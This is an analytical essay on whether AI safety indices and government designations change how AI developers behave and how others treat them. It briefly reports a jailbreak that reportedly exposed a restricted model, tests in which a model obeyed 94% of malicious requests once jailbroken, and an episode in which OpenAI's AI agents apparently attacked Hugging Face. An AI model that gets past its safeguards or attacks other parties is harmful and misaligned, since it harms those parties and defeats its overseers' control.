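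Scrutiny could have the opposite effect. A large customer might demand an outside audit before renewing a contract, or an insurer might ask for proof that the developer has secured its model weights. Managers would then be less likely to cut safety spending, because it would protect revenue. In the model, f is the sum of the effects of lost revenue and scrutiny. If lost revenue contributes +0.2 and scrutiny −0.3, f is −0.1, and a gap of 10 shrinks to 0.3 in five rounds instead of 0.8.

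For AI, the answer also depends on what the gap measures. A developer that loses a lot of money may have worse safeguards, but it may also have to train a less capable model. Its safety grade could then fall even though the maximum harm its systems could do has decreased.

### What a researcher would have to measure

Both kinds of loop would show up in an index as falling grades, so the index alone can't distinguish them. A researcher would need a measure of risk that doesn't depend on how much attention the developer gets. One option is to give every developer the same tests for the same number of hours, using testers who don't know the grades.

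| Measurement | Loop that raises the risk | Loop in the record only |
|---|---|---|
| Known faults and incidents | Increase | Increase |
| Hours of outside testing | May stay the same | Increase |
| Faults found by a fixed test with equal effort | Increase | Stay the same |
| Safety staff, spending and testing before release | Decrease | May stay the same |

Even if the fixed test finds more faults, the label may not be the cause. The researcher would also have to show that publishing the grade changed the developer's revenue, recruitment or inspections, that this change weakened its safety work, and that the weaker safety work increased the risk. Each step needs a comparison with what would have happened without the label. Showing that scrutiny corrected the problem would require the same chain of evidence, but with more safety work and fewer faults. A developer that cut its safety team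 before the grade came out can't have done so because of sales it lost afterwards.

Finding p is especially difficult because it requires similar developers that nobody has labelled. Researchers who study credit ratings have large databases. *Is There a Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Credit Rating* uses propensity-score matching, which compares companies that had a similar estimated chance of receiving a rating, and separately corrects for the possibility that the rating and the default have a common cause. FLI grades only nine AI companies, but most of the obvious candidates for an ungraded comparison group are among them. Developers would also have to share their safety budgets and staff numbers for several years, including years when their grades were bad.

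## What AI safety indices have changed for developers

AI indices have clearly changed what some developers publish, but it is much less clear whether they have changed how developers behave or how others treat those developers. The best record comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), the 100-item checklist of what companies disclose about their models. Its team has scored companies three times and in 2024 noted which information was new.

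### What companies published in 2024

For the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in October 2023, researchers searched the web for what ten companies had made public. The average score was 37. For the second edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) kept the same items and the same standard for earning a point, but asked companies to report on each item themselves. Fourteen did, and the average rose to 58.

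About two thirds of that rise came from information that had not been public before. The average company disclosed new information on 16.6 items, but this added only 14.2 points to its score because some of the new answers fell short of the standard. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, released its first model card for its main model. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, revealed that training its model took 74 days on 1,024 chips and emitted 207 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The index almost certainly caused most of these disclosures. Any one company might have published such figures anyway, but fourteen companies were very unlikely to have volunteered answers to the same 100 questions within a few months.

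It is harder to tell whether companies responded to the published score or simply to being asked. A researcher who sent the same questions and promised not to publish scores might have got some of the same answers, and those wouldn't be a label effect. The 2024 scores from Bommasani and colleagues allow a rough test, because the team had already scored eight of the 14 companies in 2023. If a poor score had pushed those eight to disclose more, they should have done much better in 2024 than the six newcomers, but they averaged only about one point more.

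A 2017 audit of face recognition found that systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii worked much less well for some demographic groups than for others. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) found that these three companies had narrowed the gaps considerably a year later. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, had gaps about as large as the first three companies had in 2017. A label effect would produce this pattern, and the FMTI scores don't show it.

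The FMTI may still have had an effect that the comparison does not show. All six newcomers had agreed to take part, and four of them release open models, whose developers tend to score higher, so they may have been more open to begin with. They could also read the 2023 criteria and the first ten companies' scores, and may have reacted to those scores, as employers did when OSHA publicly shamed a nearby factory.

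The new disclosures were concentrated in areas where companies had the least to lose. Companies' share of the available points rose from 17% to 51% on computing power and from 23% to 69% on the rules for how a model should behave, but fell from 20% to 7% on access to training data. Some companies told the index's team that they feared lawsuits over their data or wanted to protect trade secrets. Others didn't have the information, or couldn't easily get their lawyers, engineers and executives to agree on releasing it. The index seems to have led companies to accept some inconvenience but not legal risk.

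Some companies also gained points without revealing much. New disclosures were most often about the workers who produce or label training data, mostly because several companies said they had used no such workers. OpenAI gained one point overall, and its only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn an inaccurate tool for detecting machine-written text.

### Why the average fell in 2025

The average dropped back to about 41 in 2025, but the scores of companies that the team graded more than once do not suggest that companies withdrew nearly everything they had disclosed the year before.

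| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| Average of the first six | 36 | 54 | 43 |
| Average of these nine | – | 55 | 49 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

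(Wan and colleagues give Meta 28 in one place and 31 in others, and Anthropic both 43 and 46. The higher figures fit the yearly changes and the overall average that they report.)

The overall average fell by 17 points, mostly because the index covered different companies. The average of the nine companies in both editions fell by only 6. The five that left the index had averaged about 63 in 2024, while the four that joined, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged about 22. Among the nine, IBM and Writer gained a lot and the other seven all lost points, so the 6-point fall isn't typical of the group.

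The questions changed too, with only nine of the 100 items staying the same, 55 new ones, and 36 adapted from old ones. Some became harder, so a company that could once earn a point for loosely describing what its model can do now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model for. Other points became easier to earn. For example, a company that rents its computing power can now get the point for energy use by saying that it doesn't have the figure and naming the supplier that does. Nobody has scored the same documents under both sets of rules, so the net effect is unknown.

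Seven companies filled in their own reports in 2025, down from 14. The researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and Mistral, which had written their own in 2024. The companies that reported on themselves scored about twice as high as the rest. Part of this gap is a real difference in openness, since these companies also scored higher on six items that outsiders can easily check, such as whether a company has released its model weights (an average of 4.6 points, compared with 3.5). But the others scored only about a quarter lower on those items, so much of the remaining gap is probably due to information that the researchers couldn't obtain or didn't find.

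The researchers compared their own searches with an AI agent's, which found relevant information they had missed on an average of 13 items per company. They added this information to the 2025 reports. The 2023 team had no such help and presumably missed information too, which would make the 2023 scores too low and the measured rise from 2023 to 2024 too large.

Some of the decline is real, though. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power in 2024 but didn't name a source in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much data and energy it used for training. Meta published a technical report on Llama 2 but none on Llama 4. Mistral's flagship model was open in 2024 and closed in 2025. Wan and colleagues link such losses of transparency to AI's shift from a research field to a commercial market. Scoring these companies every year didn't prevent the losses.

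The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) continued to draw out information from companies. After seeing their first scores in 2025, companies clarified or corrected 18.9 items on average and gained nearly 10 points. The index covers how companies protect their model weights. Wang and colleagues had found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing adequate about this protection by the end of 2024. In the 2025 FMTI, eight of 13 companies disclosed enough to earn the point, and Wan and colleagues say that some did so because of the index. The two studies cover different companies and use different criteria, so the improvement is probably smaller than it looks.

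To get a good score, IBM copied the format of the team's sample answers in almost every reply, and it got 95. At least some of its answers were informative. IBM disclosed that one of its models had cost about $10 million, of which only $2 million went on the final stage of basic training. Writer was the only other company in the index to disclose what its main model had cost.

### Do large companies only try to avoid the bottom?

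Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies try to avoid particularly low rankings but have little incentive to be highly transparent. Their evidence is that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked near the middle in 2025. All five belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Their rankings are what we would expect if the suggestion is right, but they don't show that the companies were aiming for the middle.

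Their positions in 2024 are a better test. Anthropic came tenth of 14 that year, OpenAI eleventh, Google twelfth and Amazon thirteenth, and only Adept, a start-up, scored lower. If these companies cared mainly about staying off the bottom, they had good reason to disclose more the next year. But all four scored lower in 2025, even as they rose to between fourth and seventh place. Mistral had dropped far below them, and the four companies that joined the index all scored lower than they did. The scores show no sign of an effort to escape the bottom, although the questions had changed, and a company could have worked hard and still lost points under stricter rules.

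The 2023 results fit the first half of the conjecture better. Amazon, Inflection and AI21 Labs had the three lowest scores that year. Within months, AI21 Labs gained 50 points and Amazon 29, two of the three largest gains, while Inflection declined to take part again. Very low scores may therefore lead companies to respond, sometimes by withdrawing. However, companies near the bottom had the most room to improve, and AI21 Labs isn't a large company.

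Large companies don't rank in the middle of every index. When Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their promises to the White House, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each with at least 60%. Those promises cover work that big developers have the staff to do and like to publicise, such as testing models for dangerous abilities. The FMTI, by contrast, gives about a third of its points for disclosing data, computing power and other inputs, which the same companies guard closely. This suggests a simpler explanation, that large companies disclose what they can with little effort or commercial risk, and their rank depends on each index's criteria.

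The second half of the conjecture, about weak incentives, has more support. The four companies in the 2025 index that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68 points, while those that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of that model's risks, so it has reason to ask about training data and testing, which a consumer probably won't do. But IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which account for the difference, may also have less to lose by revealing how they train their models than companies competing to build the most capable one. Amazon, the fourth company that sells mainly to businesses, scored only 39.

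### An older index of technology companies

Bommasani and colleagues call it "notoriously difficult" to say why companies change what they disclose. Few companies explain their reasons, and several pressures usually act at once. They cite Kogen (2022) as an unusually close study of this question, focused on the Ranking Digital Rights index. That index scores large technology and telecoms companies on their policies for privacy and freedom of expression.

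Kogen read Ranking Digital Rights' internal documents about the 2018 edition of its index and interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. She concluded that the index had clearly influenced companies. An account of the civil society interviews, published by Ranking Digital Rights, also describes such indices as a resource for activists seeking media coverage of an issue. Her study is better evidence than a change in scores, because it includes what people inside companies said about the index. But companies that agree to discuss an index are likely to be the ones that take it seriously, and interviews can't show what those companies would have done without it.

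The organisation's supporters have also called the impact of the index "clear", in an article published by HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, citing meaningful improvements by 17 companies between 2017 and 2018. But they had no comparison group, and companies were rewriting their privacy policies in those months for the European Union's new data-protection law, which took effect in May 2018. Some of the 17 would surely have improved anyway.

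More recent editions have been less encouraging. Ranking Digital Rights (2025) reported that the biggest technology companies were stagnating and in some cases becoming less transparent. The Investor Alliance for Human Rights described the same results slightly more positively, saying that most companies had made some progress, although none scored above 50%. Chinese companies improved faster than others, under pressure from their regulators. After Elon Musk bought X, its score had the sharpest fall in the history of the index. Microsoft ranked first, although its score had not improved since 2022. A regulator or a new owner seems to have mattered more than the index.

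### Four editions of FLI's grades

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has graded AI companies' safety practices four times, in November 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. It graded six companies at first and now grades nine. Most of the known changes in grade have been small. Google DeepMind rose from a C- in July 2025 to a C in December, and still has a C. Meta got a D in two editions and then a D+. OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek slipped in the latest edition.

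Meta's recent improvement is the change most likely to have resulted from the grades. FLI credits Meta with a more detailed safety framework and with rewarding outsiders who report flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. But Meta also answered FLI's survey for the first time, which counts towards the grade. FLI also notes that five companies, including Meta, published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union, so the law alone could explain Meta's new framework. xAI was another of the five, but its grade fell, which accounts for part of Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth.

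The main claim that the index has changed companies comes from FLI's own chair, Max Tegmark, who told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that the number of answers "shows that they care". The article quotes no company that confirms this. Five companies answered in July, the same number as in December, when FLI asked one fewer company.

A better test would use the advice FLI publishes with each set of grades, which lists changes it thinks would raise a company's score with fairly modest effort. In July it told OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the company's safety advisory group, and told Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to publish a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy. If companies make the changes FLI recommended to them more often than equally easy changes it recommended to other companies, the index probably influenced them.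 FLI's next edition could provide the first evidence.

The most important recent change by companies went against FLI's advice. The July report found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their systems approached agreed danger limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. FLI has asked Anthropic to reverse the change, which it made in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

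These four companies have the best grades in the index and all answered the survey, so they probably follow it most closely. They might have dropped the promises sooner without it. But when they had to choose between a safety promise and freedom to keep up with competitors, fear of a worse grade didn't stop them from dropping the promise.

Anthropic lost little by the change, keeping its C+ and its first place. FLI averages six domains, so if a company drops a full letter grade in one domain for weakening a promise, its overall score falls by 1 ÷ 6, or about 0.17 points. In July Anthropic led OpenAI by 0.38 points. Its lead is even safer when its closest competitors weaken their own promises in the same period, since they presumably lose points too.

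### Customers, investors, insurers and lawmakers

An index could also change how others treat a company, but the FMTI and Future of Life Institute (FLI) reports don't measure whether companies with low scores lost funding, sales or insurance cover. FLI's page on its index lists press coverage but names no investor, buyer, insurer or official. This is weak evidence that few of them use the grades. FLI would have good reason to advertise such use, but they could consult the index without telling FLI.

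The best evidence of a change in treatment concerns customers. Some developers told Bommasani and colleagues that they took part in the 2024 FMTI because customers had asked how transparent their products were. Others said they already told customers far more than they told the public. So some buyers care about transparency, but that doesn't mean they care about the scores. A buyer who can get the facts from a developer under a confidentiality agreement may have no use for a public score.

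Governments are also large customers, and Bommasani and colleagues suggest that they could demand transparency when they buy AI. They point out that in the United States, a law that forces companies to publish information can conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. Purchasing terms might avoid this problem because a company that wants a contract agrees to them. They give no example of a government that has written FMTI scores into a contract. If one did, it would be using the index as a rule, as the aid agency did with the Doing Business indicators, and even a one-point difference could matter.

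Investors have used the older technology index. Its publisher, Ranking Digital Rights, has supported shareholder proposals at Meta, Alphabet and Amazon, and the Investor Alliance for Human Rights quoted an asset owner who welcomed the 2025 results and wanted companies to consider such risks in how they are run. All three companies develop AI, but the index scores them on human rights, so this is weak evidence of how investors would respond to AI safety grades. Because Ranking Digital Rights helps with the proposals, they don't show that investors sought out the index on their own. A proposal also doesn't change a company's funding, since its supporters are asking managers to do something and usually keep their shares.

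According to Ranking Digital Rights, big investors often rely on ESG agencies when deciding how to vote their shares. The same reliance made MSCI's ratings influential with ESG funds. The publisher of an AI safety index might therefore influence more invested money by persuading one of these agencies to include the index's grades than by appealing to shareholders one at a time.

An insurer could use a developer's safety grade to set its premium. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes how insurers sometimes make their customers safer by charging risky ones more, inspecting them, requiring precautions or refusing to cover them. Insurance also has the opposite effect, because a company worries less about an accident when someone else will pay for it. Trout examines when the first effect outweighs the second.

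Trout thinks it could for rare catastrophes at leading AI developers, but that it probably won't by default. Insurers competing for business may set prices too low, and some have encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information. He proposes that governments require developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through one specialised insurer that the developers own together. He works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the idea, though he says the company didn't fund the research.

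A public index could help such an insurer with its first assessment, but it would be a poor basis for the price, because FLI's grades don't measure how likely a catastrophe is or how much it would cost. The insurer could also demand documents that FLI never sees. If it based the price on the letter grade anyway, developers would have a new reason to write documents that score well, which is the box-ticking that Trout warns about.

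Wan and colleagues make the strongest claim of political influence. They write that the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index was incorporated into the EU AI Act's transparency rules for general-purpose AI and into the Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress. They do not say which provisions came from the index.

The FMTI could plausibly have influenced some details of the European rules, but it is unlikely to have inspired their basic idea. In June 2023, four months before the first FMTI, the European Parliament voted to make developers publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. Negotiators hadn't yet settled the final wording, so the index could still have affected it. The American bill's similar name and subject don't prove that its drafters used the index, and the bill puts no duty on any developer unless Congress passes it.

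The EU's rules have also influenced the FMTI, whose team aligned its 2025 questions about training data with the EU's template for these summaries. Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, was among the 13 experts who wrote the EU's code of practice for such models. His work on the index may well have shaped what he contributed, but lawmakers and officials can use a researcher's knowledge without looking at any company's score.

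Even if the claim is entirely right, it doesn't describe a label effect as defined here, which would require an official to treat xAI differently because of its score of 14. The EU's transparency rules apply both to xAI and to IBM, which scored 95. An index that gives lawmakers a list of questions can change how a whole industry is treated, perhaps more than any grade could, without changing how anyone treats one company relative to another.

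The new rules will also make later editions of the FMTI harder to interpret. Wan and colleagues expect scores to rise from 2026 because of the duty to summarise training data. If the average does rise, the law will be at least as good an explanation as the index's influence.

### Eight days in July 2026

FLI's index came out during a week when much else happened, so investigations of AI developers after July 2026 don't necessarily show that officials responded to its grades.

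| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 July | At a UN conference on AI in Geneva, Secretary-General António Guterres and the computer scientist Stuart Russell give dire warnings |
| 7 July | FLI publishes its grades |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's AI agents attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |

An investigation of OpenAI that began in August or September came after all four events. The attack is a much better explanation for it than the C grade from FLI, a nonprofit. FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so officials couldn't have learned anything about the attack from the grade.

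Officials who followed the grades would have started with the three companies that failed, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. OpenAI came second, so if scrutiny went mainly to OpenAI, the attack explains that better than the ranking does. Even a new inquiry into xAI wouldn't necessarily be an effect of its F, because officials might look more closely at every developer after such an attack.

The letters and orders that open an inquiry would help show whether the grades prompted it. If officials ask only about the attack, the attack is enough to explain the inquiry. If they quote FLI's report, or ask a company why it has no whistleblowing policy, the index may have played a part. An inquiry that started before 7 July could have been a response to the December grades, but not to the July ones. Even a citation wouldn't prove influence, because an official who has already decided to investigate may add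 a bad grade to make the case look stronger. The most convincing evidence would be an internal memo, written before 11 July, that recommends an inquiry because of the grade.

The UN conference causes a similar problem for press coverage, because a rise in news about AI safety that week could have come from either the conference or the index. Axios reported the warnings from Geneva and the index in the same article, and Russell spoke at the conference and was one of FLI's seven reviewers.

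### What nine companies can show

Suppose nothing else had happened in July, and a researcher wanted to know whether good grades increase funding. She compares funding growth over the next year at the four companies with the best grades and at the other five. Growth varies widely for reasons unrelated to safety, so she assumes it has a standard deviation of 60 percentage points within each group. This number is made up, but it is not extreme for young companies, which may double their funding one year and raise nothing the next.

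To be statistically significant at the 5% level, the difference between the two averages has to exceed

t × s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) = 2.365 × 60 × √(1/4 + 1/5) ≈ 95 percentage points

Here s is the standard deviation, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of companies in each group, and t is the standard test's critical value for nine companies in two groups. If funding grew by an average of 120% in the well-graded group and 40% in the other, the gap of 80 percentage points would not be statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval would run from −15 to 175 points, so the data would be consistent with anything from a slight disadvantage for well-graded companies to a very large advantage.

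With nine companies, the true effect would have to be even larger, about 130 points, for the researcher to have an 80% chance of a significant result. To have the same chance with an effect of 20 points, which would still be a lot of money, she would need about 140 companies in each group, far more than there are leading AI developers.

One company often raises far more than the rest, so she might compare funding ranks instead of amounts. There are 20 possible pairs of a well-graded and a badly graded company, and the result would be significant only if the well-graded company had raised more in at least 19 of them, or less in at least 19. A single badly graded company with a rich backer could prevent that.

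Nine is also too high a count, because at most five of the companies depend on outside investors for their AI work. Google funds Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba fund their own AI work, and a Chinese hedge fund owns DeepSeek. In a comparison of two of the five with the other three, the difference has to exceed about 174 points.

Using all four editions of the index wouldn't help much. She would have more than 25 grades, but they belong to the same few companies and hardly change between editions. She would in large part be measuring whether investors prefer Anthropic to xAI, and they may have many reasons for that.

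The grades may still affect funding, but a raw comparison of so few companies couldn't detect an effect of any plausible size. A researcher could instead study investors, as Doshi and colleagues did with country ranks. She could describe the same invented AI developer to several hundred investors, tell some of them that it had an F for safety, and ask how much they would invest. Their answers would show whether investors care about the grade at all, though not how much money real developers gain or lose because of it.

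## Government designations, developers' own danger labels and country classifications in AI

A developer can lose customers within days of a government designation, so the consequences are easier to see than those of a letter grade. They are harder to interpret, though, because a designation usually comes with a legal restriction. If the Pentagon bars its contractors from using a company's software, a contractor that cancels is obeying the bar. A supermarket that cancels has no such duty, so its decision is better evidence of the label's own effect. Advisory grades impose no legal restriction, so any response to them is voluntary, like the supermarket's.

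### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Anthropic was the company with the best grade from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). One of the two laws the Pentagon used defines such a risk as the risk that an adversary could sabotage or subvert a national security system. No American company had received the label before, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

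The dispute began over contract terms. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since November 2024, and the Pentagon had cleared the company for top-secret work after vetting it for 18 months. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed, except for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company he would designate it a risk unless it dropped the exceptions by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Anthropic refused, and the government took four measures within a week and a fifth, on different grounds, in June.

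| Measure | Date in 2026 | Legal basis | What it ordered | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President Trump's directive | 27 February | None cited | All federal agencies must stop using Anthropic's technology | Judge Rita Lin blocked it in March and ruled against the government in August |
| Hegseth's contractor ban | 27 February | None cited | Military contractors must end all business with Anthropic | Same; the government's lawyer had conceded that it had no legal effect |
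| First designation | 3 March | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Anthropic may not supply the Pentagon's national security systems | Judge Lin struck it down in August |
| Second designation | 3 March | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | The Pentagon may remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work | An appeals court upheld it on 25 September; Anthropic wants a rehearing |
| Export controls on two models | 12 June | Export control law | No foreign national may use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | The Commerce Department lifted them on 30 June |

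Anthropic's loss of Pentagon business is a poor example of a label effect. Everyone in the case, including Anthropic, agreed that the Pentagon could stop using Claude and find a supplier with fewer conditions. The Pentagon would probably have done so after the talks failed, even without calling Anthropic a risk, so most of this loss belongs in the counterfactual, T₀.

Civilian agencies also dropped Claude. The Treasury and the Federal Housing Finance Agency announced that they were ending all use of it, and the General Services Administration removed Anthropic from its AI platform for federal agencies. These agencies were following the president's directive, so their decisions were an effect of the restriction.

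Private businesses had more choice. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about their association with it. Three nearly signed deals worth over $180 million in total fell through, and potential partners demanded the right to cancel unilaterally. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which isn't part of the Pentagon. This comes from declarations by Anthropic's executives, who needed to show serious harm to win an injunction. Judge Lin accepted it as concrete evidence.

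Even these losses weren't caused by the label alone, because Hegseth had also announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 24 March the government's lawyer conceded in court that this statement had "absolutely no legal effect at all" and said the Pentagon didn't intend to drop contractors for using Claude in unrelated work. By then customers had gone more than three weeks without knowing this, and law firms had told clients with government contracts to prepare alternatives to Claude.

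If a company that makes army boots had used Claude to answer customers' questions and dropped it in early March, it might have feared that Anthropic would sabotage its software, thought the law required it to leave, or wanted to avoid angering the administration. Only the fear of sabotage responds to the risk the label describes. The reported reactions fit the other two motives better, since many large customers signalled that publicly choosing Anthropic over a competitor wasn't worth it. Banks treat countries on FATF's grey list somewhat similarly, limiting business with them more than anyone has ordered.

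The three failed deals come to about 0.5% of Anthropic's revenue, which thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* gives as $35 billion for the twelve months to September. These are only the losses that Anthropic could identify within a few weeks. In March its finance chief projected that it could lose between hundreds of millions and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, depending on how broadly customers interpreted the measures.

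Government agencies provide less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, which describes the prospectus for the company's planned initial public offering. The designation may partly explain why this figure is so low. Before the dispute, Anthropic expected several hundred million dollars in annual recurring revenue from the public sector in 2026.

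### Two courts and one risk

The courts disagree about whether the label describes a real risk. In August Judge Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* quotes her conclusion that Anthropic's technology is "no riskier" to national security than any other "black box" AI model. In the other case, the appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority held that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it performing certain tasks. The majority also held that the company's motives didn't matter.

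The rulings concern different laws, so both can stand. Both are also consistent with a middle position, that the risk exists but isn't specific to Anthropic, since any developer can train a model to refuse a task. If so, a difference in risk can't explain why the Pentagon treated Anthropic worse than its competitors. The appeals court's majority would presumably reply that Anthropic had already put restrictions into Claude that the Pentagon didn't want.

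The surviving designation is a cleaner test of the label's effect than the confusion in March, because it covers only work for the Pentagon and doesn't bar Anthropic from other government work or private business. If companies with no Pentagon contracts still avoid Claude because of the designation, they are reacting to the label rather than the restriction. Nobody seems to have published figures on this, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic told investors the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the case ends.

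On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

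### Eighteen days without Fable

The June export order restricted two of Anthropic's products rather than the company itself. It barred foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5, the company's most powerful public model, and Mythos 5, a more capable model released only to selected users. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to switch off both models for everyone to be sure of complying, presumably because it couldn't check every user's nationality.

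According to reports summarised by RANE (2026), a document that Amazon gave the government triggered the order. It described a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that gave access to Mythos 5. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen found only minor, already known flaws, and that other companies' models could find them without a jailbreak. If that is right, the government treated similar risks differently, but Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem. Some observers saw the order as further punishment for the Pentagon dispute, according to Fortune (2026).

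The Commerce Department withdrew the order after 18 days, once Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The restriction alone explains why Anthropic sold no access to either model during those days. Any effect of the label could only appear afterwards, among customers who were free to return but chose not to, and nobody seems to have counted them.

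### DeepSeek and Z.ai

Several governments restricted the Chinese developer DeepSeek within weeks of the release of its R1 model in January 2025. On 30 January, Italy's data protection authority used European privacy law to order DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices on 4 February, citing security. South Korea's privacy regulator suspended new downloads of the app later that month and allowed them again in April.

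The best-known American evaluation of DeepSeek came after these decisions, so it can't have caused them. On 30 September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model had complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Officials can cite this evidence for later restrictions, but the Commerce Department also promotes American AI, and its secretary presented the results as proof that American models were ahead.

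The same evaluation found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by almost 1,000% since January, while governments were restricting the company. R1 was new, capable and free, so downloads would have risen anyway, and banning DeepSeek from officials' phones doesn't stop a programmer from downloading the model onto her own computer. The increase therefore doesn't show that the bans failed or that they gave DeepSeek useful publicity. To find the effect of the label, a researcher would have to compare private users in countries that had banned DeepSeek from government devices with those elsewhere.

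In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, on the Entity List, on the grounds that its research helped to modernise China's military. Suppliers need a licence to send a listed company goods and technology covered by American export law, and the department usually refuses. American rules already kept the most advanced AI chips from all Chinese companies, so the listing restricted Z.ai's access to chips less than it might seem.

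The listing doesn't bar anyone from investing in Z.ai. The company raised money from Chinese state-backed investors within months, and in January 2026 it raised more than HK$4 billion by selling shares in Hong Kong. It might have raised even more without the listing, especially from foreign funds. But separate US rules on investment in Chinese AI took effect the same month as the listing, so a lack of US money wouldn't prove that the listing deterred investors. A Chinese state fund may even take a US government listing as a sign that a company is important.

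### The EU's category of systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second, would reach that total in about 29 days. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, though it can argue that its model doesn't belong in the category. The developer must also test the model against attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

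These duties began on 2 August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties are clearly an effect of the restriction, because they cost the developer money even if no customer has heard of the category.

The label itself probably has little effect on competition among the leading developers, because most of them have at least one model above the threshold. Similarly, a warning on every brand of cigarettes may put people off smoking but gives smokers no reason to change brands. The label could influence a business choosing between a large model and a small one, but the two would also differ in price and ability.

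A regression discontinuity design would work poorly at the threshold, because developers know where it is and can stop training just short of it to avoid the duties. Few models are close to it, and the label and the duties begin together, so even a good estimate would combine their effects. No study seems to have measured whether crossing the threshold changes a developer's funding or sales.

### Does a danger label sell?

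Developers also put danger labels on their own products. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Under the 2025 version of that policy, a model can qualify as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's full cyber abilities. Anthropic had already restricted its Mythos model for similar reasons.

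Some critics suspect that developers' own danger labels are advertisements. A model that can find flaws in software is dangerous, but it is also useful to a bank that wants to find the flaws in its computers before criminals do. A developer that calls its model too dangerous for general release therefore tells the bank that the model is good at this work. The bank may believe this more readily than an ordinary boast because the developer gives up sales by holding the model back. Investors may conclude that the developer is ahead of its rivals and offer it more money.

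The Pentagon's behaviour fits this argument to some extent. Hegseth said that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" at the same meeting where he threatened to designate Anthropic a risk. He also suggested that he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply it. After the designation, the government kept discussing possible work with Anthropic on Mythos. Danger clearly didn't deter the government, but officials could have wanted Mythos because of what they knew it could do, regardless of how Anthropic labelled it.

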